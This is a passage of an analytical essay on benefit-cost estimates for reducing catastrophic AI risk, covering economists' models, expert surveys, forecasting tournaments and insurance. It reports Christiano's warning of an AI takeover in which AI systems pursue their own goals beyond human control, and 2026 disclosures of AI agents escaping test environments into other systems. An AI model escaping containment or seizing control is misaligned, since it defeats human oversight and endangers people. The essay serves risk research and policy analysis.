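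Precaution can also create new dangers. Weitzman asked how to compare the worst outcomes of climate change with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering, and whether his reasoning would stop all progress if taken too literally. He had no full answer. An AI policy could raise the same problem if it delayed defenses against pandemics, or if cautious countries stopped developing AI while less cautious ones continued.

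The same dispute appears in *Superintelligence*, a debate published by The Cognitive Revolution over whether to ban AI that far surpasses human abilities. Tegmark defended a moratorium until there is broad scientific consensus and public support. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, emphasized experimentation, international competition and the practical difficulty of such rules. Tegmark's position puts the burden of proof on those who want to build the technology, so the uncertainty that leads McGinnis to oppose regulation is a reason for a ban under that position.

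Governments that agree to act still have to choose a measure that works, and the effectiveness of existing proposals remains uncertain. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar therefore surveyed 24 US-based specialists in AI technology and policy to identify the most promising measures.

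## Benefit-cost calculations made for AI risk

Several economists and philosophers have applied the benefit-cost formula to AI, using their own numbers for probability, loss, effectiveness and cost. Only Shulman and Thornley's calculation produces a benefit-cost ratio. The others estimate how much a society should spend on AI safety, or the most it would pay to eliminate the danger. Those amounts are very large, but they aren't evidence of a high return, because a society might be willing to pay a great deal for safety even if no available measure would reduce the risk.

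### A $400 billion package, mostly for pandemics

Shulman and Thornley report a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 for a $400 billion package. They assume it would cut the ten-year probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, and the package would save an average of about 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, so a 7% discount rate reduces the benefit to $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost.

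The table shows what happens to the ratio under other assumptions.

| Fall in ten-year risk | Value per life | Discount rate | Benefit | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.1 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $1.6 trillion | 4 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |
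| 0.01 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $161 billion | 0.4 |

(The second and last rows apply their formula to combinations they don't report. For the third, they say only that the ratio is over 5.)

The values per life and the discount rates are official ones, but the fall in risk is Shulman and Thornley's own judgment. They consider 0.5 percentage points the better estimate and 0.1 a cautious one. They put the ten-year risk of a catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at about 1.85%, so the package would remove about 27% of that risk on the better estimate and 5% on the cautious one.

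To defend the lower number, they ask the reader to imagine a very large set of worlds, each consistent with what people know about ours. The package has to prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 of every 1,000 of these worlds. They call this a low bar, and many readers will agree. But the thought experiment only restates the 0.1 percentage points in a form that is easier to picture. Engineers who estimate that a flood wall is 80% effective can support the figure with the heights of the wall and the water, while the thought experiment provides no comparable evidence.

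The ratio also provides little evidence about AI in particular. The items Shulman and Thornley list add up to about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. About 94% of the listed spending would go to protection against pandemics, including $122 billion for a network to detect new germs in waterways and wastewater. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, or 3%. They argue in a footnote that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves against ordinary pandemics alone. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. The case for most of the package therefore rests on the same kind of evidence as other pandemic estimates, and the package might return more than it costs even if the AI work achieved nothing.

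### The break-even for AI alone

The AI share should be tested separately. If lowering the ten-year probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, a $10 billion program breaks even when it lowers that probability by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. With the higher value per life and the 3% discount rate, the break-even reduction is about 1 in 160,000. To return $5 per dollar on the cautious assumptions behind the $646 billion figure, the program would have to lower the probability by 1 in 13,000.

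How demanding this is depends on how large the danger was to begin with.

| Ten-year probability of an AI catastrophe | Share of the danger that $10 billion must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 15% |
| 0.001% | Impossible |

The first row is close to the estimate Shulman and Thornley rely on, a 10% chance over a century. Someone who accepts a risk that high should reject the $10 billion program of research and regulation only if they believe it would remove less than 1/600 of the risk. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the program would have to remove 15% of it to be worth the cost, and someone could reasonably doubt that it would.

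The break-even figure also assumes that safety spending can't make things worse, which some people who work on AI risk doubt. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so more than a thousandfold) is an Effective Altruism Forum post about a later calculation by the economist Charles Jones. One commenter on the post observes that many people in the field accuse others in it of having increased the danger through badly planned projects, and fears that a sudden $100 billion a year could do more harm than spending nothing.

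The possibility that a program does harm can greatly reduce its expected return. Suppose the $10 billion program would lower the probability by 0.01 points if it worked as planned, which would return $6.50 per dollar on the cautious assumptions. If it has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of raising the probability by the same amount, the expected reduction is only 0.002 points and the return is $1.30 per dollar. At odds of 55 to 45, the program loses money. Badly built flood walls can also do harm, as the embankments on the Rohini did, but engineers can usually tell whether a wall will reduce or increase flood damage.

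Shulman and Thornley have a good argument that the first money spent would reduce risk more per dollar than later money. They estimated that the world was spending less than $100 million a year on catastrophic AI risk when they wrote, so $10 billion over a decade would raise annual spending at least tenfold. They also expect returns to fall quickly as spending grows, because each safety measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. In their example, a disaster happens only if two things go wrong, each with a 10% chance, so the total risk is 1%. One measure halves the first chance and another halves the second. Whichever measure comes first removes half a percentage point of risk, but the second removes only a quarter of a point.

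### Jones's condition for the best amount to spend

The forum post discusses a calculation from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025). The calculation finds the best amount of safety spending, not the return on a given program. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and AI safety over a period of some years. Safety spending lowers the probability that AI kills everyone at the end of the period. The person should keep spending on safety until the last dollar brings as much benefit as it would through consumption. At that point the marginal benefit-cost ratio is 1, as it is at the height where the town should stop raising its flood wall.

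Jones rearranges this into a condition with three terms:

Safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk of extinction falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low estimate, meaning that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He uses 1% for the probability of extinction. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average American consumption at $56,000 a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so he concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be best.

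That is only a first pass, because effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises. In the full calculation, Jones assumes a curve in which the risk is 1% without any spending and can never fall below 0.5%. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75% in the baseline given in his August 2025 slides. He assumes the danger comes at the end of ten years, and he lowers the value of life to $7.5 million because people will be older by then.

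On these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 8.3% a year if the initial risk is 0.5%, or to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

Jones also shows that the best spending is zero when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the amount people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If either the danger or the effectiveness of spending were five times smaller, the product would be 0.6, and society should spend nothing.

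To deal with the uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and optimal spending was zero in only 13% of the runs.

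Jones had no data favoring any value within each range over another, so he treated them all as equally likely. Wider or narrower ranges would have given a share other than 33%, so that figure is not the probability that AI safety spending is useless. Jones told Gilson that he can't give the exact right number, but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

### A check on the baseline

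Converted to dollars per person, the baseline program returns about 25 cents per dollar spent. GDP per person is about $86,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $136,000. This lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 to each person at $10 million per life. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000 per person, less than the program costs.

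The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years of GDP, because his period lasts ten years, but he measures the value of life in single years of consumption. His model therefore values each life at about ten times the figure he intended, relative to the money spent. His rule for when to spend nothing has the same fault. Spending for ten years instead of one removes more risk but costs ten times as much, so the number of years should cancel out. When it does, the baseline product is 0.3 instead of 3, and the optimal spending under the rule is zero.

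The table solves Jones's equation both ways, with his other baseline inputs unchanged.

| Risk without spending | Best yearly spending, Jones's units | Best yearly spending, consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 2% | 23% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8% |
| 10% | 40% | 16% |

With consistent units, spending is worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. A rough recalculation of the simulations suggests that the best amount to spend would be zero in about five out of six runs, instead of one in three. The August 2025 slides use the same inputs and give the same results as the paper. The abstract of the published chapter repeats the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

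Jones's broader claim could still be right. The survey he cites, of more than 2,500 AI researchers, had a median risk estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the corrected model still justifies very large spending at those levels. Even at a 1% risk, counting one future generation would justify spending about 2.7% of GDP a year. His initial calculation also still justifies spending, but less of it. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's income, so spread over ten years it comes to 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion for the United States.

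Jones's curve also starts from a guess about what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve and works back to the first dollar. No government is about to spend that much, and the first few billion dollars might go to cheap measures that work well. On Jones's curve, a billion dollars lowers the risk by about 0.000012 percentage points. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate for their package, it lowers the risk by 0.00025 points, about 20 times as much. Both calculations favor much more spending, but their estimates of what the money would do differ by a factor of about 20, and neither estimate comes from observation.

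A break-even calculation doesn't require the curve relating spending to risk. In the slides, Jones considers spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, easy to justify. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, each year's $100 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 34,000. Spending 1% of GDP for a decade would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 points to break even. These claims are more modest than the model's figure of 15.8% of GDP, and readers can judge them without taking a position on the model.

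### What the money would buy

Jones introduces his estimate with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP in 2020 as people stayed home to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed the paper at a conference, points out a more basic difference in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* During the pandemic, people knew that staying home reduced infections, but with AI, both the catastrophe and the investment that would prevent it are less clear.

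He also suggests a comparison with climate change, whose dangers are more predictable than those of AI. The United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change. When he spoke, companies were investing about 1% of GDP in AI. Under Jones's baseline, the country would spend about 16 times that amount on making AI safe.

Lashkari also doubts that safety spending and AI development are separate choices. In Jones's model, AI arrives on its own schedule and society decides only how much to spend on protection. But most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast or in what form companies develop AI. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, arguing that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement drastically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable.

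If Gans is right, the cost in the formula is the income and medical progress that people would give up by waiting, rather than a research budget, and it could be far larger than $10 billion or even $100 billion. His claim is too strong, because Shulman and Thornley's list includes research on making AI systems do what people intend and on understanding how they work, and neither requires a slowdown. But this research lowers the risk only if companies use the results, which may slow them down. Jones ends his slides by asking which strategies would be effective, including whether to slow down or to concentrate on narrow uses of AI such as medicine.

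### The price of removing the danger

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, leaves out safety measures. It compares two worlds from the viewpoint of a planner who acts for all of humanity. In one, AI takes over economic decisions and is certain to serve people well. In the other, AI might kill everyone. The planner calculates what share of consumption people in the safe world could give up, every year and forever, and still be as well off as people who face the risk.

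In the central case, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption. Avoiding a 1% chance of immediate extinction, followed by another 1% chance 50 years later, would be worth about 25% in the central case and at least 10% in every case tested.

The 87.5% is less of a sacrifice than it sounds because, in that case, output grows by 30% a year after AI takes over. People who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years and many times richer within twenty. A government that took the same share today, before any such growth, would be asking for a much larger sacrifice.

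More importantly, the percentage is the most that people would pay for complete safety, not the return on any measure. In the flood wall example, the 100-year flood costs the unprotected town an expected $51 million over 50 years at a 3% discount rate, so the town should be willing to pay up to that amount for perfect protection. That amount doesn't depend on which wall the town builds, but the return does. A $10 million wall returns $4.10 per dollar if it stops 80% of the damage and about 50 cents if it stops 10%.

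Published benefit-cost ratios for disaster risk reduction always include an estimate of effectiveness, even if it is a poor one. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, but their model contains no safety research, no budget and no estimate of how much a dollar of spending would reduce the risk. Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that some available spending would remove a worthwhile share of that risk.

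A weak version of that premise is enough when the budget is small. If Americans would give up a quarter of their consumption, about $4.7 trillion a year, to escape the smaller of the two risks, then a yearly budget of $50 million, as in 2020, is worthwhile if it removes about 1/95,000 of that risk. A budget of 1% of GDP would have to remove about 1/15. The argument therefore gives much better support for the claim that $50 million was too little than for any estimate of how much would be enough.

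The result also depends on the planner's risk aversion. In exchange for 30% growth, a planner with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.7 would accept any chance of immediate extinction short of certainty. The highest acceptable chance is 45% with a coefficient of 1, 0.28% with 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 with 2.

Growiec and Prettner consider coefficients above 1 realistic, but they used 1 to calculate willingness to pay because higher values would have the planner give up almost everything. Lashkari, in his comments on Jones, infers a coefficient between 0.3 and 0.8 from studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income. Growiec and Prettner caution that nobody knows whether a coefficient estimated from people's saving and spending describes how humanity should treat the risk of its own extinction.

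### Stretching the value of a life

All the dollar figures for AI depend much more on the value of a statistical life than disaster ratios do. Avoided casualties make up less than half of the benefit of American disaster grants but all of the benefit in Shulman and Thornley's calculation.

The value of a statistical life is estimated from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and Shulman and Thornley stay fairly close to that range. Their package lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800 over a decade, costs about $1,200 per person, and provides a benefit worth about $2,000 per person. Jones applies the value to a risk of 1%, which is a hundred times larger than 1 in 10,000. The result is $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. For a 10% risk it would be $1 million, which most people don't have. His model partly corrects for this, because a dollar becomes more valuable to people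 as safety spending reduces their consumption.

Health economists often value a year of healthy life instead of a whole life, which gives lower figures. At $100,000 per healthy year, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit of their package at $412 billion, barely more than its cost. At the older American benchmark of $50,000, the benefit would be about half the cost. They reply that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it since the mid-1990s. They add that many measures within the package would pass a benefit-cost test even at that figure.

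The value of a statistical life also measures the loss when people die one at a time and everyone else carries on. Judith Chevalier, an economist who commented on Jones's paper, writes that his method must assume that the loss of all human life equals the sum of the individual losses. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) then uses spending on asteroid defense as evidence of what societies actually pay to avoid extinction.

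She estimates that the chance of an asteroid destroying all or much of the United States was about 2.4 in a million per year, and that American efforts since 2015 have roughly halved it. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation and costs about $3 billion. This implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses. At $750,000 per life, Shulman and Thornley's most favorable benefit-cost ratio falls from 20 to 1.3, and their cautious one from 1.6 to less than 0.2.

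Government spending doesn't always reflect how much citizens value lives, though. Chevalier cites a 2023 poll in which only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defense, and 60% thought it should be NASA's highest priority. She offers two explanations for the low spending. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths, or they may value avoiding it highly but find tiny probabilities hard to judge and so put little pressure on politicians. If the second is right, asteroid defense is another case of neglected prevention, and estimating the value of lives from the low spending would undervalue them.

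Growiec and Prettner give a reason to think extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. A family or population can recover from individual deaths by having children, but nobody can recover from extinction. Evolution should therefore have made people more averse to a risk that everyone shares than to the same risk falling on individuals separately. Choosing between these views requires a moral judgment about what is lost when no one is left, and data on wages in dangerous jobs are irrelevant to it.

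Chevalier also objects that countries share the benefits of preventing an AI catastrophe. A country that strengthens its own buildings keeps the benefit, and one that develops a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. But if AI could kill everyone, one country's safety spending protects all countries, so each has a reason to let others pay. She notes that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defense and that other countries spend hardly anything. The problem could be worse with AI, because a country that restrains its own developers may lead others to speed up. Shulman and Thornley see the shared benefit as an opportunity. A $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost the United States more than the $646 billion it would gain, but it would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

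### Clearing a higher bar

The disagreement with the UK policy practitioner, who wanted a ratio of at least 3 to 1 and preferably 5 to 1, is partly about which test applies. American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration, and a ratio above 1 is normally enough for those regulations. A finance ministry with a fixed budget funds the best projects first, so a program returning $1.60 per dollar can lose to a road returning $3.

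Shulman and Thornley mainly answer that 1.6 is a lower bound and that they expect a ratio of at least 5. They add that the calculation leaves out smaller catastrophes, the lives of people in other countries and the likelihood that people dread death by famine or plague more than death on the road. Without discounting, the package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, which they consider better value than many transport and environmental rules. But the higher ratios all require accepting either their judgment of 0.5 points or both the higher value per life and the lower discount rate. A higher ratio that depends on that judgment won't satisfy a ministry that asks for 5 to 1 because it distrusts the judgment.

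Global health charities are a harder comparison. In another comment on the forum post, written with the help of AI, a reader points out that the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million Jones uses. Counting the 5 billion deaths worldwide in Shulman and Thornley's definition, the $10 billion for AI would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500, to match that. This is 26 times the break-even reduction. The comparison is fair for a donor who cares equally about people everywhere, but less relevant to the US government, which routinely spends millions of dollars to save one American life and would be choosing between AI safety and other domestic programs.

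Shulman and Thornley deliberately do not count the lives of future generations as a benefit. If the loss of all future people matters as much as some philosophers believe, almost any sacrifice today is worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. They expect that voters would never accept a policy built on that premise, and that a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk nearly as much. They would account for concern for the future through what citizens say they are willing to pay for it. At $5 per American, that is $1.65 billion a year, which they think would be enough to build large refuges where survivors could start again.

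## Evidence on the probability of an AI catastrophe

The benefit-cost calculations for AI use probabilities based on someone's judgment. Jones used a 1% chance of extinction. Shulman and Thornley used a 10% chance over a century from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord got that figure by multiplying two of his own judgments, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would destroy humanity's future if developed.

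An engineer can check the probability of a flood against river records. The equivalent record for AI covers only the four years or so since the release of ChatGPT and contains no catastrophe. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe had been 10%, four years without one would happen 66% of the time, and at 1% they would happen 96% of the time. The record therefore favors 1% over 10% by only about 1.5 to 1. Even that ratio overstates the evidence, because the early systems probably couldn't have caused a catastrophe.

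### Surveys of AI researchers

Most estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe come from asking people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, about 2,600 of whom answered one of three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment."

| What might cause it | Answers | Median | Mean |
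|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The answers are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely, but its median estimate is twice as high. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

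A benefit-cost analyst would also have to choose between the median and the mean. The mean is about three times as high because some researchers gave very high answers. An analyst who thought each respondent equally likely to be right would use the mean, which would roughly triple the calculated benefit of any safety measure.

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and the views of the rest are unknown. The choice of respondents can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the first question. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher numbers in the 2023 survey. They may know more, or they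 may have studied the subject because it already worried them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives some support to the first explanation, since it found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

A later survey reports much higher probabilities, but for a much smaller event. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. They put 18 of the 24 listed risks at 10% or more.

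In that study, though, a catastrophe means more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy. A bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Shulman and Thornley's threshold of 5 billion deaths is 5,000 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths, so the 21.5% doesn't belong in their formula. Saeri and colleagues also say that one expert may have been thinking of financial losses and another of deaths, and they describe the results as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies.

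### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters usually take more care than survey respondents, because they have to explain their numbers and can win prizes for accuracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 included 89 experts on various threats and 80 "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and economics. They forecast the probability of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In 2026, the tournament's organizer asked a different panel of AI experts about the same kind of catastrophe. The table gives the median forecasts.

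| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2022, the experts' forecast of the probability of an AI catastrophe was about 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about six times for 2100. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median forecast was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

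*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses Shulman and Thornley's method to convert the XPT forecasts into dollar values. At the superforecasters' 0.73% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, removing one-hundredth of the risk would be worth $8.4 billion to the United States. At the experts' 5%, the same calculation gives about $58 billion.

Participants in the tournament had four months to persuade each other, but their forecasts hardly changed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people may have looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would be proved wrong for decades. In a smaller follow-up, 22 people with opposing views worked together. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the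 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of some shorter-range questions that have since been resolved. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI did reach that level. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and the experts 24.6%.

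The experts' forecasts of AI progress do not establish that they are also right about the danger. Over all 38 resolved questions, which included climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no relationship to the risk they saw in AI. The questions about AI tested how capable it would become, but the groups disagree partly about whether capable AI would kill people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* has the same limitation. It covers a group in which three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something like extinction. Their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly right, but accurate forecasts of test scores are weak evidence for a forecast of extinction.

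The 2026 forecasts in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June of that year. "Slow" progress means that by 2030 AI is only a capable assistant, and "rapid" progress means that it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. To get a single probability from these forecasts, an analyst would have to know how likely each scenario is. In an earlier round, the panel seemed to give rapid progress a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* disputed this reading because the organizers had asked members what share of the panel would eventually say that this scenario came closest to the truth. The organizers later corrected the report.

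### A warning for the next three years

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a much higher estimate for a much shorter period. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after such a takeover.

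Christiano was more specific in an interview a week later. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless they slowed down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his view as a 50% chance of disaster if they press ahead as fast as they can. These estimates are compatible because each depends on a different assumption about what the companies do.

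Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He has worked on this problem for longer than almost anyone and sits on OpenAI's safety committee, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. His warning should raise the estimate of someone who had relied on surveys from 2023, since AI has improved so much in the meantime. But it is one person's judgment, and the coming year will hardly test it, because even if he is right, there is about a 90% chance of no takeover.

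### Wording and agreement

Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The tournament's organizers also asked members of the public how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X," after seeing examples such as the chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) or of a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

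Both versions can bias the answers. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage, while a list of tiny odds makes 1 in 20 look absurdly high. More generally, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but overestimate them when asked to think about the event. Grace and colleagues suspect that AI researchers' training with numbers protects them from this to some extent, but their survey shows that wording affects researchers' answers too.

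Averaging many forecasts cancels some of these errors, and the tournament's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's. But averaging can't cancel an error that everyone shares, such as one caused by the form of the question. The tournament's background material also listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%, so even its participants did not start from independent positions.

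Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts with known outcomes. Nobody has such a record for global catastrophes, so agreement among forecasters can't show that they are well calibrated.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the first question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models' closer agreement doesn't show that they are more accurate, because their answers aren't independent. Kauk thinks the answers largely echo published estimates in the training data, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The newest models agree even more closely, which may only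 mean that they learned from more of the same texts.

### From small incidents to large ones

Seismologists estimate the frequency of earthquakes too rare to appear in their records by counting smaller ones. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude. A region with 100 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in a decade would typically have about 10 of magnitude 6 or more and one of magnitude 7 or more. The method works because faults produce small and large earthquakes in the same way and instruments detect nearly every earthquake above a modest size.

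Records of small AI incidents are incomplete. The AI Incident Database and a similar OECD monitor collect reports of harm, largely from the news. Their counts rise when journalists pay more attention, and they omit whatever companies keep private. They also don't record how often people used AI without harm, so nobody can use them to calculate a rate of harm. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had escaped their test environments and entered other computer systems. These events are more relevant to loss of control, and they make the first steps of a takeover more plausible. But developers decide what to look for and publish, and a handful of disclosures can't show how often an escape would lead to something worse.

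The 2026 expert panel also forecast smaller events. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The chance of an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then was 1% or 5%, depending on AI progress. The minimum death toll for the larger event is at least 16 million times higher, but the panel's forecasts make it only 12 to 62 times less likely. If AI events followed the curve that fits past epidemics, where doubling the death toll makes an event about 40% less likely, the larger event would be about 200,000 times less likely.

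The experts seem to think an AI catastrophe would differ in kind from smaller AI accidents. They expected the smaller events to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, whereas a takeover would work differently. If they are right, counting the smaller events is little help in estimating the probability of a takeover. But their forecasts are thousands of times too high if they are wrong and AI disasters become rarer with size at the rate epidemics do.

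Small AI events can also change the probability of large ones through how people respond to them, which isn't true of earthquakes. Some of the panel's forecasters expected early disasters to lead governments to impose safeguards before anything killed a tenth of humanity. But small events could also make large ones more likely, since people can get used to incidents that end harmlessly.

### What insurers will cover

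An insurance premium reflects an estimate of probability that the insurer has backed with money. If an insurer charges $10 million a year for $1 billion of cover against an event, it presumably thinks the yearly chance is below 1%. Companies can buy some insurance against AI failures. Since 2018, Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered cover for AI systems that perform worse than their makers promised, a risk it can estimate from test results.

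Other insurers have sought to limit their coverage of AI. In late 2025, three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer can absorb one client's large loss much more easily than losses that the same faulty model causes for thousands of clients on the same day, and there are too few past claims to estimate how likely such simultaneous losses are.

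These exclusions are evidence that insurers find AI risk hard to price, but they don't show that the risk is high. Ordinary policies also exclude war and nuclear accidents. In 1957, American insurers would insure each reactor for only $60 million, so Congress had the government cover the next $500 million.

Insurance premiums can't measure the chance of extinction, because no one would survive to make a claim. The same is true to a lesser degree of any loss larger than the insurance industry's assets, since insurers would go bankrupt and pay only part of the claims. Premiums are therefore a way to test estimates of moderate AI losses, and may become a better one as claims accumulate, but they can't be used to test the probability that calculations such as Shulman and Thornley's depend on.

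### How the ratio changes with the risk

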